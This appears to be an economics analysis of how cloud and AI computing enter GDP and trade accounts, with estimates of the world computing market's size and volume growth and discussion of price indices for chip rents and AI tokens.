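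Much of the difference comes from where the computers are. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the world's data-center capacity is in the United States. If a German company rents a server in an AWS data center in Frankfurt, the computing is part of Germany's GDP, even though Amazon reports the sale in its worldwide revenue.

Suppose the German company pays $100 to Amazon's local subsidiary, which pays its US parent $20 for software and keeps $30 as profit. US exports rise by $20, perhaps in another category, such as license fees. The $30 of profit belongs to Amazon and adds to US national income, but not to US GDP, because the production took place in Germany.

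The subsidiary and the parent also decide what to charge each other. If the parent charges $40 instead of $20 for the same software, US exports double and the German subsidiary's profit falls by $20, even though the customer pays the same amount and the same server does the work. Carpinelli and colleagues say it is unclear how much these internal prices affect the revenue and profit that US companies report.

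Even the cloud company may sometimes find it hard to tell where a job ran, because its software can move work between data centers. The SNA draft suggests that statisticians follow the payments instead, and check that exports minus imports match the gap between what a country produces and what it uses.

Servers that foreign companies place in US colocation buildings add little to exports, because the United States exports only the hosting. The servers count as investment in the owner's country.

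The $350 billion in cloud revenue that Carpinelli and colleagues cite in their discussion of US GDP is worldwide revenue, so a large part of it belongs in other countries' GDP.

Exports of computer services have so far added little to GDP growth. They make up less than 0.3% of a GDP of roughly $32 trillion, so a 15% increase in these exports adds about 0.04 percentage points. Subtracting the growth in imports leaves about 0.02 points.

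### Do most computing services go to final users?

Carpinelli and colleagues assume that "a large share" of computing and AI services goes directly to final users, but say they know of no data on the split. They reason that companies outside the AI industry have only begun to adopt AI, so they can't yet be using much of it as an intermediate input. Based on this assumption and a short payback time for new data centers, they conclude that selling the services could soon add about as much to GDP as building the data centers has.

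The SNA draft, by contrast, states that businesses use cloud computing services primarily as an input into producing other goods and services. This general description includes no figures and covers all cloud computing, including payroll systems and websites, so it doesn't rule out a different split for AI.

The US input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others, aren't detailed enough to answer this question. Highfill and colleagues note that the tables have product categories for three kinds of powered circular-saw blades for woodworking but none solely for AI. The SNA draft says that countries may need to add detail on cloud services to their classifications.

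Without such tables, one can only look at the main groups of final users separately.

Households buy very little AI directly. Customer data from two US banks suggest that 2 to 3% of households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month, according to Knightley. Across about 130 million households, that comes to $0.6 to $1.4 billion a year. The data may miss subscriptions that people buy through app stores, but even ten times as much would be small compared with cloud revenue.

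AI labs matter far more, because training a model counts as investment. In the September 2026 quarter, OpenAI was paying Microsoft at a rate of about $40 billion a year. If all of that was for final use, either as research or through subscriptions, and all $88 billion of US computer services exports came from the three largest clouds, the total would be $128 billion, or 29% of the clouds' $440 billion run rate.

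This estimate leaves out Anthropic and other labs, government departments, and companies that rent computing for their own research. Including them could raise the share considerably. But both amounts it includes are too high, because some of OpenAI's computing is used to answer questions for businesses, which is an intermediate use, and many companies besides the three clouds export computer services. A large share is therefore plausible, but there is no good evidence for a majority.

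The assumption is more convincing for AI computing alone. Monitor reported that AI makes up a third of revenue in the whole market. If the same share holds for the three largest clouds, their AI revenue is about $147 billion a year, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are more than a quarter of that. A few labs may therefore account for most of this revenue, and much of the computing they buy is for research.

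Many of the labs' own customers are businesses, which complicates this. Highfill and colleagues describe a software firm that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. The $25 counts as an intermediate input and the $100 as investment. If the firm would have sold the same program for $100 anyway, the AI tool moves $25 of value added from the software firm to the AI company without raising GDP.

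Business use also seems to be at an early stage, as Carpinelli and colleagues assumed. In their note *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) find that a growing share of US companies use AI, but that surveys suggest most use it only lightly. As companies use it more, more of the labs' computing will go to intermediate uses, and a smaller share of cloud revenue will enter GDP directly.

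### The building boom is a separate channel

Building and equipping data centers also adds to GDP, as investment, even before the data centers sell any services.

Much of the equipment is imported, mainly from Asia and Mexico. If AWS imports an Nvidia rack for $3.0 million, investment and imports both rise by $3.0 million. Imports are subtracted when calculating GDP, so GDP doesn't change. The subtraction removes foreign production that was counted in investment. Economists often call this a "drag" from imports, although the import doesn't make the economy smaller.

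This may slightly understate the US gain. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and Carpinelli and colleagues note that the accounts may not fully record the income from that design work as exports when the chips are made abroad.

Estimates of the boom's contribution to growth compare technology investment with technology imports. Carpinelli and colleagues made this comparison for the first three quarters of 2025. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) is the source of the Federal Reserve economists' figures for the next two quarters. BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) is the main source of the GDP growth rates for those quarters and later ones.

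| Quarter to | GDP growth, annual rate | Technology investment before imports (points) | Imports (points) | Net contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | −0.6% | Over 1 | | Almost 0.3 |
| June 2025 | 3.8% | | | 0.6 |
| September 2025 | 4.4% | | | 0.2 |
| December 2025 | 0.5% | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| March 2026 | 2.5% | About 1.2 | −0.45 | 0.73 |
| June 2026 | 2.2% | | | |
| September 2026 | 4.3% | | About −1.5 | Close to 0 |

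The net contribution averaged just under 0.4 points in the first three quarters of 2025, when GDP growth averaged 2.5%. The research firm Pantheon put it at 0.3 points, according to Fortune (2026). Consumer spending added much more in two of those quarters, 1.7 points in the second and 2.4 in the third.

In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that imports of computers and chips roughly offset the effect of investment in computers and software on growth in the September 2026 quarter. The estimate of 1.5 points for imports comes from analysts at the Russian firm Eyler, cited by Kommersant (2026), and includes telecommunications equipment. Chinn didn't show data-center construction separately. Since most construction is domestic, the full net contribution was probably a little above zero.

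In BEA's first estimate for that quarter, investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% and software investment at 9.6% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Imports grew quickly enough to offset this, partly because companies were buying before a 15% tariff on some polysilicon products took effect in December, Kommersant reports. Equipment that arrives early and sits in a warehouse counts as inventory until someone installs it. Comparing investment with imports therefore understates the net contribution in the quarter when the equipment arrives and overstates it in the quarter when it is installed.

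#### Why the estimates differ

None of these economists can separate AI from other technology. BEA's figures for computer investment include ordinary office machines, and its software figures include everything from accounting programs to tools for game developers. Carpinelli and colleagues count computers, software and some related equipment. The Federal Reserve economists also count data-center buildings and power facilities, though some of the power facilities serve factories and homes.

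They treat imports differently too. Some imported computers go to consumers, so subtracting all of them from business investment would subtract too much. The Federal Reserve economists reduce the import figure using

w = CG / (CG + CS)

where *CG* is imports of capital goods and *CS* is imports of consumer goods, excluding food and cars in both cases where they apply. If the country imports $60 of capital goods for every $40 of consumer goods, *w* is 0.6, and they subtract only 60% of the effect of computer imports. This is a rough correction, because the split for computers may be very different from the split for all goods.

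Knightley estimates a much larger contribution. He calculates that technology investment accounted for 36% of GDP growth over the year to the June 2026 quarter after subtracting imports, and 44% before. GDP grew by about 2.1% on the figures available at the time, so his net contribution was almost 0.8 points. The three previous quarters in the table average less than 0.4. To match his estimate, the net contribution in the June 2026 quarter alone would have to be about 2 points, nearly as much as the whole economy's growth.

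Part of the gap probably comes from prices. Contributions to real growth depend on volumes, so Knightley adjusts imports for inflation using US producer prices for electronic components, which have risen sharply. A larger price adjustment lowers the estimated growth in import volumes, so he subtracts less for imports. If the imported machines rose less in price than US components did, his net contribution is too high. His conclusion that AI accounts for about a third of US growth is therefore best read as a high estimate.

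In an earlier comparison, Chinn found that investment and imports had roughly canceled out in recent quarters, except in the June 2026 quarter (*“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP*, Econbrowser, 2026). BEA has since revised growth for that quarter from 1.5% to 2.2%, and for the March quarter from 2.1% to 2.5%, so the contributions for both quarters may also change.

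#### From building to renting

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spend $500 billion on data centers this year and the same amount next year, the spending remains part of GDP but contributes nothing to the second year's growth. The new data centers can still raise GDP in the second year by allowing companies to sell more computing.

The Nvidia rack costs $4.5 million installed. Of that, $3.0 million is for the rack itself, which is usually imported, and $0.12 million is for land, which GDP leaves out because nobody produced it. Installing the rack therefore adds at most about $1.4 million to US GDP, once, and less if the cooling and electrical equipment is also foreign. Rented at half of AWS's list price for 80% of the year, the same rack brings in $2.7 million a year. If all of that came from final users, a year of rentals would add almost twice as much to US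 GDP as the installation did. The rentals would add nothing if all the revenue came from businesses like the carmaker and those businesses sold no more as a result.

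## How large is the total, and how fast is its volume growing?

Rented and private computing together are worth roughly $0.9 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year worldwide, two to three times what the three largest clouds earn. The range is wide because nobody bills for private computing, so its value depends on assumptions. The volume of cloud services probably grew by 45 to 60% over the past year. Total volume probably grew less, by 30 to 45%, because companies' own server rooms are expanding much more slowly.

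### What customers pay for

Synergy estimates that spending on cloud infrastructure services was $167.7 billion in the September 2026 quarter, according to ABC Color's *El gasto mundial en servicios en la nube crece un 55 %* (2026). Rounded to $168 billion, that gives a run rate of $672 billion a year. Customers paid about $559 billion over the previous four quarters, but the run rate is the better starting point because the cost estimates below also describe late 2026.

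Published growth rates for this market differ by a few points, partly because Synergy Research Group revises its figures. Synergy first estimated the September 2025 quarter at $106.9 billion, then revised it to $108 billion. Growth from that quarter to the latest one is 57% using the first estimate and 55% using the revised one.

Exchange rates also affect the growth rate. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Annual Revenue Run Rate Topped Half a Trillion Dollars* (2026) reports that revenue rose by over $35 billion to $129 billion, or about 37%, but gives the growth rate as 35%. Synergy probably removed currency effects from that rate, as it had a quarter earlier.

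### What private computing adds

The estimate values private computing at the cost of providing it and splits it into four groups. A "point" in the table is 1% of the world's data-center capacity.

| Private computing | Low and high assumptions | Low ($ billion a year) | High ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google's own use | 15% or a third of their capacity | 45 | 128 |
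| Meta | 5% or 12% return on capital | 43 | 53 |
| Other hyperscale operators | A third or half of 16 points, at $6 billion or $12 billion a point | 32 | 96 |
| Other organizations' own servers | 40 points, at $4 billion or $8 billion a point | 160 | 320 |
| **Total** | | **280** | **597** |

**The three clouds' parents.** The three earn about $410 billion a year in Synergy's market. Operating costs take up 62% of AWS's and Google Cloud's combined revenue. If Azure's costs are similar, serving customers costs the three about $255 billion. If their own products use a share *s* of their capacity at the same unit cost, that internal computing costs

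255 × s / (1 − s)

billion dollars a year. This includes some sales costs that internal users don't cause, but it leaves out a return on capital, so the two errors partly cancel.

If the three clouds run about 30% of world capacity and use a quarter of that themselves, the other 22.5 percentage points serve customers. The same figures then put the cost at roughly $11 billion per point. At that rate, Meta's $47 billion of computing would take up about four points, which is plausible for the fourth-largest hyperscale operator.

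**Other hyperscale operators** include Apple, ByteDance, Tencent, Oracle and CoreWeave. Oracle and CoreWeave rent out most of their machines, so only part of the group's capacity is private. The low case uses a lower cost per point because the Chinese operators have few AI chips.

The rest of the total comes from organizations that run their own servers. On-premises sites had 32% of capacity at the end of 2025, and Synergy Research Group expects that share to fall by about two points a year, which would leave roughly 30% in late 2026. The estimate adds another 10 points, half of colocation's 20% share, for organizations that keep their own servers in colocation buildings. These servers are mostly older and include few AI chips, so they should cost much less per percentage point of capacity than a large cloud's. The size of that difference is a guess, and it accounts for half of the gap between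 the low and high totals.

### One dollar becomes $2.25

Adding up providers' revenue counts some computing more than once, because providers buy from each other. For example, a software company might pay an AI developer $1.00 for a model's responses. The developer runs the model on a large cloud, which has run out of machines and rents more from a specialist AI cloud. The specialist rents space for those machines from a landlord.

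| Company | Receives | Pays to the next company | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | $1.00 | $0.60 | $0.40 |
| Large cloud | $0.60 | $0.55 | $0.05 |
| Specialist AI cloud | $0.55 | $0.10 | $0.45 |
| Landlord and its suppliers | $0.10 | | $0.10 |
| **Total** | **$2.25** | | **$1.00** |

The four companies report $2.25 of revenue but add only $1.00 of value. The amounts are invented, but the large cloud's thin margin fits Andy Jassy's estimate that renting machines from others would lower AWS's margin by about 35 percentage points. Synergy's market would include $2.15 of the $2.25, which is everything except the landlord's revenue.

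Real contracts connect companies in the same way. Haranas lists Anthropic as a seller with 2% of the market, or about $3.4 billion a quarter. But Carpinelli and colleagues report that Anthropic runs its models largely on AWS. Anthropic has also contracted for several gigawatts of Google's TPUs and agreed to rent $11.6 billion of capacity from Akamai, which has about 1% of the same market. Microsoft also rents machines from CoreWeave, and Google Cloud has begun using outside capacity.

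Synergy Research Group calls its market total "enterprise spending" but calculates it from providers' revenue. In its announcement, the firm names Anthropic, OpenAI and CoreWeave among the fastest-growing providers and mentions no adjustment for sales between them.

A contract's size is a poor guide to how much double counting it causes. OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft $10 billion in the September quarter, but Synergy's market total includes only about $1.7 billion of OpenAI's own sales. Most of the $10 billion probably paid for training models and running ChatGPT. Synergy appears to leave out ChatGPT subscriptions, so it counts that computing once, as Microsoft's revenue. It double counts only the computing behind OpenAI's $1.7 billion of sales.

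Three groups probably account for most of the overlap:

- **AI developers.** Anthropic and OpenAI together have about $20 billion a year of revenue in this market. If rented computing costs them between half and all of that, the overlap is $10 billion to $20 billion.
- **Specialist AI clouds.** They earned about $23 billion in 2025 and may now be earning $50 billion a year. If larger clouds resell 20 to 50% of their capacity, that adds $10 billion to $25 billion.
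- **Software platforms.** Salesforce, SAP, Snowflake and Databricks have about 5% of the market, or $34 billion a year. If 30 to 45% of that goes to other clouds, the overlap is another $10 billion to $15 billion.

The total is $30 billion to $60 billion, or 4 to 9% of the market. It would be far larger if it also included chip sales, data-center rents and all of the AI developers' revenue.

### The total

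| | Low case ($ billion a year) | High case ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure market | 672 | 672 |
| Private computing | 280 | 597 |
| Sales between providers | −60 | −30 |
| **Total** | **892** | **1,239** |

The total is 2.2 to 3.0 times the $410 billion that the three clouds earn in Synergy's market, and 2.0 to 2.8 times their reported run rate of $440 billion, which includes some office software and hardware. This supports Carpinelli and colleagues' view that the volume of computing is probably much larger than the three clouds' revenue, although most of the extra amount in the high case comes from private machines whose value is uncertain.

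The total also combines cloud revenue, which includes the providers' profit, with a private estimate that includes at most an ordinary return on capital. If private operators charged enough to earn the same 38% margin as AWS and Google Cloud, their computing would be worth $450 billion to $960 billion, and the total would be $1.1 trillion to $1.6 trillion.

#### Why not divide by US GDP?

The total covers the whole world, so expressing it as a share of US GDP (2.8 to 3.9% of about $32 trillion) isn't useful. US customers account for 44% of the cloud market, according to ServerNews, or about $296 billion a year, which is 0.9% of US GDP.

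Even the 0.9% figure doesn't measure the cloud's contribution to GDP, because some of the $296 billion pays for computing abroad and much of it is spending on intermediate inputs.

#### The $5 trillion forecast

Synergy also publishes a much larger total that covers cloud infrastructure, online software, social media and search. It expects this total to pass $5 trillion a year in 2031. The four markets brought in $497 billion in the June 2026 quarter, up 27%, according to IT Reseller's *KI treibt Cloud- und Digitalmarkt bis 2031 auf über 5 Billionen Dollar*.

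Cloud infrastructure made up 29% of that revenue but about 40% of its growth. The other three markets together grew by about 22%. The wider total was just over $1.6 trillion in 2025, and Synergy expects it to grow by an average of 22% a year (林, 2026, *AI需要で3度の上方修正、年平均22％成長を続けるクラウド市場と米国集中が進む構造的要因*).

The wider total measures what digital companies earn, including from advertising and software, so it isn't a larger estimate of the world's computing. For example, it includes all of Meta's advertising revenue, though only about a fifth of that goes to computing. It excludes a hospital's own servers because the hospital sells no digital service. Adding the private estimate to the $5 trillion would count Meta's servers twice.

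The forecast may be too low for cloud infrastructure. Revenue in that market was $419 billion in 2025 and reached $440 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. If the last quarter only matches the third, the year's growth will be 45%, twice the average that Synergy expects for the wider total. Synergy has sharply raised its main cloud forecasts three times since ChatGPT appeared.

### From revenue to volume

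Revenue can grow because customers use more computing or because they pay more for it. To find the growth in volume, statisticians divide revenue growth by price change:

real growth = (1 + revenue growth) / (1 + price change) − 1

The three clouds' combined revenue grew 56% in the year to September 2026. The table shows how much their volume would have grown under different price changes.

| Price change over the year | Growth in volume |
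|---|---|
| −40% | 160% |
| −20% | 95% |
| −10% | 73% |
| 0% | 56% |
| +10% | 42% |
| +20% | 30% |

The cloud providers sell ordinary servers, AI chips by the hour and AI models by the token. These prices can move in opposite directions, so no single price change applies to all of this revenue.

### Ordinary cloud services

Cloud prices used to fall quickly. The price of Amazon's storage service fell by 12% a year from 2009 to 2013 and by 25% a year from 2014 to 2016, according to *Explosive Growth and Plummeting Prices in the Cloud*, a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. AWS's revenue grew by 55% in 2016. If all its prices had fallen as fast as storage, its volume would have more than doubled that year.

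Cisco estimated that traffic at cloud data centers grew by 62% a year from 2010 to 2016. This provides a separate check on volume growth, but traffic is an imperfect measure of computing, since a video can create a lot of traffic with little processing.

Price indices also have to account for better machines. In 2017, AWS introduced a new generation of servers that it said was 14% faster at the same hourly price. The price per unit of performance therefore fell by 12% (1 − 1/1.14). An index that treats the old and new servers as equivalent would miss this fall.

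In *Cloud Computing and National Accounting* (2018), economists Diane Coyle and David Nguyen adjusted for such improvements by dividing Amazon's UK prices by a measure of each server's performance. They found large price falls both with and without the adjustment. In *Cloud Computing, Cross-Border Data Flows and New Challenges for Measurement in Economics* (2020), they argued that official deflators had missed the rapid fall in quality-adjusted cloud prices.

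More recent evidence shows much smaller changes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the country's official price indices, has tested a hedonic model. The model estimates how much of a server's price reflects features such as its processor, memory and storage, and treats the rest as a pure price change. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) describes these models as exploratory work that BLS might later adopt.

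The BLS test compared list prices in neighboring quarters from 2017 to 2019. For AWS, the models that used Amazon's own performance measure estimated no price change in six of the eight comparisons. In the other two, they estimated a fall of about 3% and a rise of about 7%, both too small to distinguish from zero. The test didn't include negotiated discounts, so it can't rule out larger falls in what customers paid.

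On the regular official index, cloud prices were 2.3% higher in May 2023 than in the third quarter of 2022, according to TechTarget's *Server prices drop while cloud costs rise in PPI data*, while server prices fell by 3.9% in a single month. So the price falls of the early 2010s are no basis for assuming similar falls in 2026.

#### When a wrong price index affects GDP

If statisticians miss a fall in cloud prices, they underestimate the volume that cloud companies produce. Whether they also underestimate GDP depends on who buys the computing.

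Suppose a carmaker sells $100 of cars and spends $20 on computing in each of two years. If computing becomes 20% cheaper in the second year, the same $20 buys 25% more, worth $25 at the old price. The carmaker's real value added is then $75 instead of $80, and the cloud company's volume is $5 higher. GDP stays the same because the number of cars hasn't changed.

This calculation, called double deflation, adjusts a company's sales and purchases with separate price indices. Coyle and Nguyen stress that it matters when the price of an input such as cloud computing changes a lot. Without it, the carmaker's productivity would look higher than it was. But if the buyer were foreign, missing the fall in cloud prices would make US exports and GDP look too small.

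### The price of a chip and the price of an answer

AI computing has at least two prices, the rent for a chip and what a customer pays for a model's output. Suppose a chip rents for $4.00 an hour and generates a million tokens an hour, so each million costs $4.00. A year later, the chip rents for $5.00, but better software lets it generate 2.5 million tokens an hour. The rent has risen 25%, while the cost per million tokens has halved to $2.00.

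**Chip rents** rose at AWS, where the list price for H100 servers increased by one-third between March 2025 and July 2026, or about 23% a year. The average customer's price probably rose less, because many customers have long contracts at earlier prices. For specialist AI clouds, the index price of $2.74 an hour covers only October 2026, so it doesn't show a trend.

Newer chips aren't clearly cheaper per calculation either. AWS's list price for a B200 is 2.4 times its price for an H100, so switching saves money only if the B200 does more than 2.4 times as much work.

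**AI answers** became cheaper in 2025, at least after adjusting for quality. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for text and code models and combined them with benchmark scores, which served as a measure of each model's capability. The main index comes from a regression of the form

log(price) = constant + b × capability + month effect

where *b* shows how much more customers pay for a more capable model. The change in the month effect is the price change at constant capability.

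Zhu found that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10 to 59%. A matched-model index, which follows each model's own price over time, fell by only 7% a year. The index fell less because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model much. They release a better one at a similar price, and the index counts it as a separate product.

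The 40% estimate depends on how well benchmarks measure capability. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that developers' training data may have included the test questions. The central estimate ranges from 29 to 59% a year, depending on how this problem and measurement error are treated.

All of the fall in Zhu's main index came in 2025, half of it in two months when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Zhu found no fall between January and July 2026. The study also could not establish that the price of a completed task fell, because all of its per-task estimates are too uncertain to rule out no change. Those estimates rely on token counts measured once, in July or August 2026, and applied to every earlier month.

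Other researchers have reported much faster declines. According to Zhu, for example, the cost of completing tasks falls thirteenfold per year. Those studies track the cheapest model that meets a given standard. A deflator has to cover everything customers buy, including expensive models, so it will usually fall more slowly.

An AI developer's measured volume growth depends heavily on the choice of index. If its revenue doubles in a year, its volume rises by 115% with the matched-model index and by 233% with the quality-adjusted one. The second figure counts better answers as more output, so it doesn't mean the developer produced 233% more tokens.

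Neither token index is suitable for a cloud company that rents out chips. An AI developer that rents the same 1,000 chips for another year buys the same amount of computing, even if its models have become far more useful.

### How fast did the market's volume grow?

AI services bring in about a third of the market's revenue, according to Monitor, or $56 billion in the latest quarter. A year earlier, they probably brought in $19 billion to $23 billion. If we take the midpoint of $21 billion, revenue from all other cloud services grew from $87 billion to $112 billion. Dividing each part's revenue by its own price change gives the volume of the whole market.

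| Change in AI prices | Change in other cloud prices | Growth in the market's volume |
|---|---|---|
| +20% | +2% | 45% |
| +10% | 0% | 51% |
| 0% | −5% | 61% |
| −20% | −10% | 80% |
| −40% | −10% | 102% |

The first three rows fit the evidence best. AWS raised its prices for AI reservations twice in 2026, chips are scarce, and Zhu found no fall in token prices during the first seven months of the year. The last row assumes that prices across the whole AI part of the market followed Zhu's average for 2025 and early 2026, but most of that revenue probably comes from renting out machines. The market's volume therefore grew by roughly 45 to 60%, close to its revenue growth of 55%.

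Private computing probably grew more slowly. If hyperscale operators' private computing grew by 36%, in line with their power capacity, and other organizations' servers grew by 5%, about the rate Synergy forecasts for on-premises capacity, then the volume of rented and private computing together would have grown by between 31% and 45%. Growth in power capacity may understate growth in computing at hyperscale sites, because newer chips do more work per watt.

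### A check against installed AI chips

Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. At $2.74 an hour, the AI revenue of $56 billion a quarter would pay to rent about 9.3 million H100-equivalents, or 47% of that total. This is plausible, since Google, Meta and others keep many chips for themselves. The share must be lower by now, because companies have installed many more chips since December.

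Nvidia's revenue, $96.2 billion in its mid-2026 quarter, gives a rough idea of how many GPUs it sells. If $80 billion of that paid for AI systems at $3.0 million per 72-GPU rack, Nvidia sold about 1.9 million GPUs. Counting each as 2 to 2.5 H100s gives 3.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents a quarter. Three such quarters would have increased Epoch's total by 58 to 72%, a pace of roughly 80 to 110% a year.

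This leaves out chips designed by Google, Amazon and others, but it also assumes that earlier quarters were as large as the latest one and that buyers switched on every chip immediately. A reasonable estimate is therefore that installed AI computing power doubles each year.

Amazon's computing power appears to be growing at a similar pace. The company owned the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025 and was installing about 570,000 AI chips a quarter in 2026. If each chip equals one H100, Amazon's computing power is doubling every year. If each equals only 0.7 of an H100, as might be true of Amazon's own designs, growth is closer to 70% a year. AWS's AI revenue more than doubled in the year to June, so most of that increase probably came from additional computing.

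Across the whole market, installed chips grew more slowly than AI revenue, which rose by about 167% on the midpoint estimate. Clouds may have used chips that had been idle, rented out a larger share of their chips, or earned more by selling tokens instead of machine time. Higher prices could also explain the gap. If the volume of AI services doubled, their average price would have risen by a third, about as much as AWS's list price for H100 servers rose between March 2025 and July 2026. If other cloud prices did not change, the market's total volume would then have grown by 43%, just below the range of 45 to 60%.
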